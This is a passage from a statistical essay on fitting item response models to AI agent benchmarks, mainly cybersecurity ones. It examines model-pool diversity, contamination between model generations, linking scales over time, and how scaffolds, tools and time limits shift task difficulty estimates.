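| CWE-bench | 11 | 11 | 11.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, benchmarks without agents | 12 | 8 | 6.5 |
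| Meng and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 66 | 11 | 6.1 |
| Qwen runs on CyberGym | 12 | 1 | 1.0 |

By this measure, CWE-bench's eleven agents are a more varied sample than LiveCodeBench's 66 models, 18 of which come from OpenAI. These figures are upper limits, because different developers may also train on the same public code and security write-ups.

Training data also differ between generations, since a later model may have seen problems that didn't exist when an earlier one was trained. Meng and colleagues checked for this by keeping only results on problems published after the model's release. Their estimate of recent models' extra gain on hard problems rose from 0.45 to 0.67 logits. The rise is consistent with some older models having memorised solutions, which would have hidden part of the gain. But only about 15% of the results remained, and each model's problems came from a different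 period, so the change in problems may also have affected the estimate.

A narrow range of ability also makes difficulty estimates imprecise for very hard and very easy tasks. The average abilities of CWE-bench's top and lower tiers are only about 1.5 logits apart. For a task with a difficulty of 5, there is a 69% chance that all 44 attempts fail, and the standard error of the difficulty estimate would be about 1.7 logits even if the attempts were independent. Four attempts by one agent of ability 4 would provide more than twice as much information about that task as those 44 attempts combined. Similarly, weak agents are needed to estimate the difficulty of very easy tasks.

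To cover a wide range of models, Sun and colleagues divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked a random model from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. The twelve models have between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. One of their checks on the results table requires the average of 4p(1 − p) over the models to be at least 0.3, where p is a model's overall pass rate. This detects pools in which most models pass or fail nearly everything, but not pools in which all models have similar pass rates near 50%. CWE-bench would score 0.96 out of a possible 1 because all its agents have pass rates between 42% and 67%.

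### What random deletion and leave-one-out tests can detect

Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of BRIDGE's results at random and refitted the model. The new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones, and the new abilities had one of 0.98. Some agreement was inevitable, because the remaining results were also part of the original fit. Even if every outcome were pure noise, keeping 30% of the results would give a correlation of about 0.55. The observed 0.94 is far higher, so the order of difficulty stays mostly the same with much less data.

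They describe this as a test of sensitivity to both the model pool and missing data. But random deletion leaves the same mixture of developers, strengths and release dates, with fewer results from each. If every model in the pool had seen the solution to a task, the task would still look easy after any random deletion. Removing all the models from one developer, or all those released after a certain date, would directly test how the choice of models changes the estimates.

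Sun and colleagues refitted the difficulties with one model left out at a time, and the average rank correlation with the original difficulties was 0.990 across 21 benchmarks. But each refit keeps eleven of the original twelve models, which guarantees a high correlation. Even if each model found a different, random set of tasks hard, the average of all twelve would still correlate with the average of eleven at √(11/12), or 0.957.

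We can use the same reasoning to estimate how well two separate groups of six models would agree. In the next table, we assume that the models' results vary equally across tasks and that every pair of models is equally correlated, so the last column is only approximate.

| Case | Average leave-one-out correlation | Implied correlation between two groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Models with nothing in common | 0.957 | 0 |
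| Logic puzzles with five objects | 0.970 | 0.19 |
| Average of the 21 benchmarks | 0.990 | 0.63 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics contest | 0.998 | 0.90 |

The small difference between 0.970 and 0.998 could separate a nearly useless difficulty order from a reliable one. Leave-one-out results are good for finding a single model with too much influence, but they are poor evidence that a different set of models would give similar difficulties.

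For their four agent benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used published results with one run per task and did not report a leave-one-out test.

### Testing for a change between generations

*Differential item functioning* means that a task is harder for one group of agents than for another group of equal overall ability. Meng and colleagues use this idea to compare models released before and after September 2024. In its simplest form, their model is

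log-odds of passing = θ − b + δ × recent × hard

where "recent" and "hard" are each 1 or 0. If δ is zero, one difficulty per problem is enough for both generations. A positive δ means that recent models do better on hard problems than their overall ability predicts.

Small residuals from an ordinary two-parameter fit are poor evidence that the same tasks are hard for two generations of models. Meng and colleagues simulated data in which recent models had a true gain of 0.5 logits on hard problems, then checked whether those models beat the fit's predictions on those problems. The residuals showed a gain of only 0.016. The fit had absorbed nearly all of the gain by raising the recent models' abilities, lowering the hard problems' difficulties and increasing their discriminations.

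Estimating δ and the hard problems' discrimination together didn't work either, because the sign of δ changed with the starting values of the search. They therefore froze abilities estimated from the easier problems, which required choosing *anchors*, the tasks used to match the groups on ability. Before a small correction for bias, the estimated gain was 0.72 logits with only easy problems as anchors, 0.32 with only medium ones and 0.45 with both. All three are positive, but the size depends on which tasks the analyst assumes haven't changed.

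A simpler check, the Mantel–Haenszel method, sorts models into bands of similar ability, compares recent and older models within each band, and combines the results into a single odds ratio. Recent models' odds of passing a hard problem were 1.84 times those of older models of similar ability, a difference of 0.61 logits. This supports the main result without relying on the logistic formula, although only the lower bands contained models from both periods.

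The evidence is weakest on whether the gain extends to other developers. When Meng and colleagues resampled whole model families instead of individual models, the 95% interval ran from −0.25 to 0.73, which includes zero. The estimate stayed between 0.44 and 0.55 when they dropped any one family except OpenAI, whose removal changed it much more. They attribute the wide interval to having only eleven families, one of them dominant, rather than to the absence of an effect. That explanation is reasonable, but the data still can't show whether a new developer's models would have the same advantage.

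An average shift of 0.4 logits across a whole class of tasks is modest for difficulty estimates. A scale fitted to the older models would overstate the difficulty of hard problems for recent models by an average of 0.4 logits, relative to easier problems. Individual tasks could shift much more in either direction without changing this average.

### Splitting the pool

The most direct way to test whether the choice of agents changes the difficulty estimates is to divide the agents into two groups, fit an item response model to each group's results, and plot the two sets of estimates against each other. The analyst should repeat this with several splits, because each tests a different assumption.

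- A split by developer can reveal shared training data and methods.
- A split by release date can reveal changes between generations, including solutions that entered later models' training data.
- A split by strength shows whether weak and strong agents put the tasks in the same order.

If the Rasch model holds, the points lie around a line with a slope of 1. The line may be above or below the diagonal, since each fit has its own zero. Tasks far from the line need a closer look.

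Random error alone can make a task's difficulty estimates differ between two groups of models. If we split the CWE-bench agents into the top four and the other seven, the standard errors for a task of median difficulty are about 0.59 and 0.38 logits, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.70. A gap of more than 1.4 logits would then be unusual. If repeated attempts have a correlation of 0.6, that threshold rises to 2.3. Such a correlation is plausible, since Meng and colleagues found 0.51 for older models on hard problems and 0.76 on the others. Both thresholds are higher for very easy and very hard tasks.

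The analyst should also report these gaps in logits, because a high correlation can hide them. If each set of difficulties has a standard deviation of 2.25 logits, a correlation of 0.9 between the sets still leaves a typical gap of 1 logit per task.

When models are split by strength, a task whose curve is steeper than the Rasch model allows can get different difficulty estimates in the two groups, even if neither group has special knowledge of the task. For example, if a weak group of ability −1 and a strong group of ability 1 attempt a task with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, the weak group passes 12% of the time and the strong group 88%. Separate Rasch fits then give the task a difficulty of 1 in the weak group and −1 in the strong group.

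To test a suspicious task formally, we can add a term for the group:

log-odds of passing = θ − b + γ × group

Here γ is how much easier the task is for the second group, and abilities should be estimated from the other tasks. If many of those tasks also favour one group, the ability estimates will be biased. A common remedy is to remove flagged tasks from the anchors (the tasks used to estimate ability), estimate the abilities again and repeat the test. At the usual 5% level, a benchmark of 250 tasks would produce about 12 false alarms, so a flag is only a reason to read the logs. If the difference is real, a separate difficulty for each group describes the task better than a single average.

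The analyst can test how much the estimates depend on the developers sampled by resampling whole families, each containing every model and scaffold from one developer. If there are only a few families, leaving out each one in turn and reporting the range of difficulty estimates for each task is clearer.

Existing security data support only some of these tests. Outside researchers can split CWE-bench's agents by strength on its 100 public tasks. But CWE-bench has only one model per developer, so they can't distinguish quirks shared by a developer's models from those of a single model. The agents in CWE-bench and *SecProbe* also all come from the same period, so researchers can't yet use either benchmark to test for a change between generations.

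### Linking an old scale to a new one

Refitting a benchmark with newer agents moves the scale's zero point, so an evaluator can compare the old and new scales only if some tasks appear in both fits. In this invented example, the two fits share five tasks.

| Shared task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
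| C | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| D | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| E | 2.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 |

The difficulties of tasks A to D are each about 1.5 logits higher on the old scale than on the new one. Adding 1.5 to task E's new difficulty gives 0.8 on the old scale, which means it has become 1.8 logits easier relative to the other tasks. Perhaps someone published a solution, or newer models have learned the technique it requires. Including task E would raise the average shift to 1.86, so we leave it out of the link and investigate it separately.

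We can now convert any result from the new scale to the old one by adding 1.5. A new task with a difficulty of 1.0 on the new scale has a difficulty of 2.5 on the old one. The new pool's average agent has an ability of 1.5 on the old scale, which shows the progress that refitting had hidden. If a company set a safety threshold at 2 logits on the old scale, a new agent with an ability of 0.7 on the new scale would cross it, because its ability on the old scale is 2.2.

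For a two-parameter model, the unit may differ as well as the zero, so the conversion becomes

old difficulty = A × new difficulty + B

where A is the standard deviation of the shared tasks on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one. Tasks A to D give A = 1.02 and B = 1.51. The new task's difficulty then becomes 2.54, almost the same as before.

An error in the link moves every converted difficulty and ability together. If each task's difference has a standard error of 0.7, as in the CWE-bench split, the average difference has a standard error of 0.35 with four tasks and 0.13 with 30. Errors also accumulate when each year's scale is linked only to the previous year's. After five such links with 30 tasks each, the standard error would be about 0.29.

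Shared tasks must still be informative for both pools. If every new agent passes a task, its difficulty has no finite estimate in the new pool, so the task can't help link the two pools. An evaluator who expects rapid progress should therefore include many tasks that current agents rarely pass.

Agents can provide the link instead. To place new questions on an existing scale, Sun and colleagues run the original twelve models on them and solve for the difficulties with the abilities held fixed, as in the hand-worked example. This works only while the original models are available, and companies withdraw older models. Including some models with public weights in every pool avoids that problem, although they provide little information about tasks that are far too hard for them.

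Private tasks are safer than public ones for linking scales because later models are less likely to have trained on their solutions. The eleven agents tested on CWE-bench now average 55.0% on its 100 public tasks and 54.3% on its 150 private ones, so the two sets are about equally hard for them. If future agents improve much more on the public set, their training data probably includes published solutions, and an evaluator should use only the private tasks to link the scales.

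## How the scaffold changes the estimates

Running the same models in a different scaffold can change both their fitted abilities and which tasks look hard. The tasks stay in the same order of difficulty only if the scaffold helps about equally on every task.

### Separate terms for the model and the scaffold

The Rasch model gives each agent a single ability, θ. To separate the model from its scaffold, we split θ into two parts and add a term for how well the scaffold suits the task:

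log-odds of passing = μ_m + s_k − b_j + γ_kj

Here μ_m is the ability of model *m*, s_k is the effect of scaffold *k*, and b_j is the difficulty of task *j*. The *scaffold-by-task interaction*, γ_kj, is the extra help or hindrance from scaffold *k* on task *j*. A positive γ_kj makes the task easier than the other three terms predict.

As with the zero of the Rasch scale, the analyst has to fix some of these numbers. A simple choice is to set s and every γ to zero for one reference scaffold, and to make each other scaffold's interactions average zero across the tasks. Then s_k is the average change in log-odds from switching from the reference scaffold to scaffold *k*. This average depends on the tasks in the benchmark. A scaffold without a web browser has a worse average effect on a set of web challenges than on a set of cryptography challenges.

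If every γ is zero, switching scaffolds raises or lowers every agent's ability by the same amount, and the tasks keep their order and spacing. If γ differs between tasks, their order can change. When every agent in the pool uses the same scaffold, the fit can't separate b_j from γ_kj, because only the difference b_j − γ_kj affects the results. A task can therefore get a high difficulty estimate just because the scaffold lacks a tool it needs.

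### An interaction worked by hand

The hand-worked task has a difficulty of 0.84, based on 3, 2 and 0 passes by its three agents. Suppose all three used the same scaffold, and the evaluator then runs the same three models on the task in a second scaffold, where they pass 1, 0 and 0 of four attempts each. If we keep the abilities from the first scaffold, one pass in 12 attempts gives a difficulty of 3.01, which is 2.17 logits higher.

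Part of the increase may come from the second scaffold being worse in general. If it lowers the models' performance by 0.3 logits on average across the benchmark, the remaining 1.87 logits are specific to this combination of task and scaffold, so γ is about −1.9.

An interaction of this size can easily reverse the order of two tasks. For example, another task with no interaction and a difficulty of 2.0 in the first scaffold has a difficulty of 2.3 in the second scaffold, on the same ability scale. This task is harder than the hand-worked task in the first scaffold but easier in the second. If the analyst puts all six agents into one fit and allows only for the average increase in difficulty of 0.3, the hand-worked task gets a difficulty of about 1.5, which is wrong for both scaffolds.

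The estimate of 1.9 logits is very uncertain. The two difficulties have standard errors of 0.61 and 1.06, so their difference has a standard error of about 1.22, and the 95% interval for the size of the interaction runs from −0.5 to 4.3. If the scaffolds differed only by the average penalty of 0.3 logits, a drop at least this large would happen about 11% of the time, given each model's total number of passes. One more pass by the strongest model in the second scaffold would reduce the estimate from 1.9 to 1.1. These figures treat repeated attempts as independent and the average penalty as known, so the true uncertainty is larger.

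### Tools, time limits and token budgets

The most extreme interactions between scaffold and task occur when the scaffold lacks a tool the task requires. If a web challenge requires a browser and the scaffold has none, even a very able model will almost always fail. The results then give only a lower bound on the task's difficulty in that scaffold, even if the task is easy with a browser.

A time limit makes slow tasks look harder than quick ones that the agent would solve equally often without the limit. Suppose an agent would solve each of two tasks 70% of the time with no limit. On the first, 5% of the successful runs take more than an hour, and on the second, half of them do. A one-hour limit lowers the chance of passing from 70% to 66.5% on the first task and to 35% on the second. In log-odds, the drops are 0.2 and 1.5, so the two tasks are now 1.3 logits apart. A limit on tokens or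 steps has the same effect on tasks that require long exploration.

The limits vary widely between security evaluations. *SecProbe* gives agents two hours per attempt, for example, twice as long as CWE-bench.

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed set of 50 capture-the-flag challenges from NYU CTF Bench in D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which several model-driven agents divide the planning and execution. They varied three settings: temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is; top-p, which restricts that choice to the most likely words; and the maximum number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

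| Setting | Values tried | Claude 4 Sonnet, tasks solved | GPT-4.1, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | Most at 1 (38) | Most at 0.6 (21) |
| Top-p | 0.25 to 1 | About 32 to 34 up to 0.85, 38 at 1 | Most at 0.9 (21) |
| Maximum tokens | 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 | Most at 4,096 (38) | 20 at 4,096, 10 at 8,192 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that high temperature and top-p help strong models explore. But Claude 4 Sonnet's highest score in all three comparisons, 38 solved tasks, came at their default settings (temperature 1, top-p 1 and 4,096 tokens). The matching scores suggest that all three comparisons use the same run, and if so, one lucky run would make all three defaults look best. The gap between 33 and 38 solved tasks could also be chance, since each configuration gets one attempt per task.

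GPT-4.1's drop from 20 solved tasks to 10 is stronger evidence. Chance would plausibly explain the drop only if the two token settings gave different outcomes on about 22 or more of the 50 tasks. The drop is about 1 logit in the overall pass rate, so a setting that many papers mention only in an appendix can matter as much as a large difference between models.

These results are totals, so they don't show whether the setting lowered performance equally on all tasks or changed their order of difficulty. Shao and colleagues offer a clue about which tasks might be most sensitive. They graded how closely each agent's steps matched an expert's solution, and the grades were lower on binary exploitation and miscellaneous challenges. They suggest that these challenges require more interaction with a remote server, which adds overhead and ways to fail. A scaffold that handles such connections better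 might therefore help on these tasks and make little difference on challenges with only local files.

A language model also sorted the failures by cause. Gaps in knowledge were the most common cause, and infrastructure or environment faults were among the rarest. This suggests that the failures came from the tested models rather than the scaffold. But the language model may have attributed some failures caused by missing tools to gaps in knowledge, since logs rarely show what an agent would have done with better tools.

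### How well model and scaffold effects add up

*Agent psychometrics* fits the model above without the interaction term. Each agent's ability is the sum of a model ability and a scaffold effect, and each task has the same difficulty in every scaffold. The researchers applied it to four coding benchmarks, none of which is a security benchmark: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, in which agents try to make programs run faster.

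The hardest test for the agent side of the statistical model was predicting the results of new pairings of model and scaffold. The researchers hid some agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together, and then predicted which tasks those agents would pass. The table gives the AUC of these predictions.

| Prediction for a new pairing | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
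|---|---|---|
| Each task's pass rate among other agents | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold effect | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary Rasch fit that has seen the hidden results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum predicts nearly as well as a fit that includes the results being predicted, so an evaluator can use it for a first guess at how a known model will do in a known scaffold. The guess is less accurate in logits than the AUC suggests. For 30 unseen pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 logits on average, so a task with a predicted 50% chance of being solved might really have a 31% or 69% chance. Running about ten randomly chosen tasks gave an estimate of similar accuracy.

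The results are weaker evidence that model and scaffold effects are additive. The researchers also tried using the smaller of the model and scaffold values as the agent's ability, instead of their sum. This would mean that a better scaffold can't help when the model's value is already the lower one. The AUC for held-out results on SWE-bench Verified was 0.937 with the minimum and 0.939 with the sum, and this difference is too small to establish which assumption is correct.

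These tests also have little bearing on whether scaffolds change the order of the tasks. An ordinary Rasch model has no scaffold-by-task interaction either, since it gives each task one difficulty for all agents. Matching its accuracy shows that two numbers can replace a single ability estimate for each agent, but not that the difficulties are the same in every scaffold. To test that, the researchers would have had to fit the interaction and check whether it improved the predictions.

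Many of the scaffold effects are uncertain. In the combined fit, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear with only one agent, so an unexpectedly good or bad result from that agent can be counted as an effect of its scaffold. According to the paper, scaffolds that appear once with a capable model tend to rank high. The paper also cautions that adding separate model and scaffold effects may stop working as companies train models alongside specialised scaffolds. The fit would then need another term for how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold.

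The sum can also be used to compare benchmarks, provided that scaffold effects are stable from one benchmark to another. Leaderboards rarely have agents in common, but they often share models or scaffolds, so the researchers used these shared parts to put all four benchmarks on one scale. On that scale, GSO's average difficulty was 3.8 logits above SWE-bench Verified's. If the scaffolds that connect two benchmarks add 0.5 logits less on one of them, every difficulty estimate for that benchmark will be about 0.5 logits too high.

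Evidence from another field also suggests that scaffolds matter less than models on average. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of three models, each in two scaffolds, across eight scientific domains. The study measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, then used these scores, the scaffold and the type of task to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

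One scaffold prompted the model to alternate written reasoning with actions, and the other used a structured format for calling tools. Both had the same standardised tools, however, so the comparison can't show what happens when a scaffold lacks a tool. The average effect could also be small even if scaffold and task interact strongly, since a scaffold could make half the tasks one logit easier and the other half one logit harder.

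### Two scaffolds on the same security tasks

*SecProbe* gives the most direct comparison of scaffolds on security tasks, because every model attempted the same repair tasks in both mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2. It reports that the models rank in broadly the same order in both scaffolds, but their pass rates change with the scaffold. The next table shows the models with the three highest pass rates, with those rates converted to numbers of tasks.

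| Model | Passed in mini-SWE-agent | Passed in Terminus-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95 (26.91%) | 100 (28.33%) | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 (25.21%) | 92 (26.06%) | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84 (23.80%) | 88 (24.93%) | 4 |

The differences are equivalent to 0.04 to 0.07 in log-odds, which is tiny compared with the gaps between models. None of them is clear evidence of an effect. Even if GLM-5.3 had passed five extra tasks in Terminus-2 and lost none, a five-to-nil split in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

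Average scores, which give credit for partial repairs, were higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Terminus-2. Kimi K3, for instance, averaged 76.43 points in mini-SWE-agent and 75.07 in Terminus-2. With a pass mark below 100, the tasks might therefore look easier in mini-SWE-agent.

Similar totals can hide large interactions between scaffold and task. GLM-5.3 could have passed the same 95 tasks in both scaffolds plus five more in Terminus-2, or it could have passed 30 tasks only in Terminus-2 and 25 only in mini-SWE-agent. Both cases would produce the published pass rates, but the scaffolds would disagree on five tasks in the first case and 55 in the second.

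The outcomes for individual tasks would settle this. The researchers don't fit a scaffold term, but their data are structured in a way that would allow one. Nine models per scaffold are few for measuring the interaction on a single task. Even if every model had a 50% chance of passing, the estimated difference between a task's difficulties under the two scaffolds would have a standard error of 0.94 logits. The typical size of the interactions would be much easier to estimate, because all 353 tasks provide evidence about it.

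### Why CWE-bench can't separate the effects

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran each of their eleven models in only one scaffold. Eight ran in OpenCode, which works with models from many companies. The other three ran in their own developers' scaffolds: Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity.

For the three models in their developers' scaffolds, we can add any number to the model's ability and subtract it from the scaffold's effect without changing any prediction. Claude Opus 5.5 might therefore be the strongest model in the set or a typical top-tier model in a particularly good scaffold, and more attempts would not help us tell which.

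A model sometimes does better in another scaffold than in its developer's own. In *Agent psychometrics*, Claude Code has one of the lowest scaffold effects, −0.71, because Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench in several other scaffolds. Muse Wonder reached the top tier of CWE-bench in OpenCode, with a pass rate of 66.1%.

Eight of the eleven agents use OpenCode, which makes their models safer to compare with each other but gives OpenCode a large influence on the estimated difficulties. If OpenCode makes a task 1 logit harder and the other scaffolds don't, the task's estimated difficulty rises by about 0.7 logits.

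Outside researchers could separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model on the 100 public tasks, because the released software lets them choose each separately. Running the three models not yet tested in OpenCode, with four attempts per task, would cost about $3,800 if their average costs stayed the same. This would give results for all eleven models in one scaffold, and for three of them in a second.

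The same gap makes it hard to link CWE-bench with *SecProbe*. GLM-5.3 is the only model in both, and it passes 42.0% of attempts in CWE-bench and 27% to 28% in *SecProbe*, a difference of 0.6 to 0.7 in log-odds. We can't conclude that *SecProbe*'s tasks are harder by that amount, because the two benchmarks also have different scaffolds and time limits.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

The way to separate the effects is to run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks, with the same limits and the same rules for scoring. Comparing a model with itself removes most of the unknowns. Among models that pass a task in exactly one of two scaffolds, with one attempt in each, the odds that they passed in the first are

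P(passes only in scaffold 1) / P(passes only in scaffold 2) = e^((s_1 + γ_1j) − (s_2 + γ_2j))

The model's ability and the task's difficulty cancel out, and so does any special strength the model has on the task, provided that strength is the same in both scaffolds. In the worked example, the exponent is 2.17 and the odds are about 9 to 1, so about nine in ten of these models would pass in the first scaffold.

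A moderate version of this design has six models, three scaffolds, 100 tasks and two attempts at each combination, or 3,600 attempts in total. CWE-bench used one scaffold per model and cost roughly $19,600 for 11,000 attempts, an average of about $1.78 each. At that rate, the moderate design would cost about $6,400.

Twelve attempts per task on each scaffold would be enough to measure the average scaffold effects well, but each task's interaction would still have a standard error of at least 0.8 logits. It is therefore better to treat the interactions as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimate its standard deviation, τ, from all the tasks together. This prior also shrinks the individual estimates toward zero, and the shrinkage is large for the interaction of 1.9 logits in the worked example.

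| Standard deviation of interactions between the two scaffolds (τ) | Best estimate of the interaction's size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 |

If τ is close to zero, one list of difficulties is enough for all scaffolds. If τ is 1 logit or more, the evaluator should publish a separate difficulty for each scaffold, at least for the tasks with the largest interactions. To check whether the interactions are real, the evaluator can hold out all attempts for some combinations of model, scaffold and task, and see whether the interaction term improves the log score on them.

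Here too, extra models help more than extra attempts. Even if attempts were independent, an evaluator would need about ten models, with four attempts per model in each scaffold, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 1.9 logits on a single task.

Evaluators who want to measure the effect of a particular tool or limit should change only that. Switching from Claude Code to Codex changes the prompts, tools and memory together. Running one scaffold with and without a browser, or with a one-hour and a four-hour time limit, shows the effect of that one feature. Comparing results with a safety filter on and off requires the provider's cooperation. The filter's effect should be attributed to the model and the task, since the filter usually comes with the model.

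### When a full crossing is too expensive

Not every model has to run in every scaffold. If all six models run in a common scaffold and three of them also run in each of the other two, there are 12 model-scaffold pairings instead of 18. Each additional scaffold needs at least two or three models, because with only one, the analyst can't separate the scaffold's general effect from how well it suits that model.

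An even cheaper check is to run only the cheapest agents on part of the benchmark. The four cheapest in CWE-bench are DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Mistral Large 4, Hy4 Preview and GLM 5.3. At their average costs, running all four in a second scaffold on 40 tasks, with four attempts each, would cost about $230. The 40 tasks should cover the range of difficulty and include some that probably need special tools or long runs. This pilot can show whether the tasks keep roughly the same order of difficulty in both scaffolds, but it would provide little information about the hardest tasks because these models rarely pass them.

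An evaluator who can run only one scaffold should describe the estimates as difficulties in that scaffold. The published table should name the scaffold and its version, list its tools, and give the limits on time, tokens and steps. For each task, it should also show how many attempts ended at a limit, how many failed because a tool was missing or broken, and how many were stopped by a safety filter. If 30 of a task's 44 attempts ran out of time, readers can see that its high difficulty may disappear with a longer limit.

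Applying a scaffold effect from another benchmark is a poor way to correct the difficulties. It shifts every task's difficulty by the same amount, so it can't undo changes the scaffold made to the order of the tasks.
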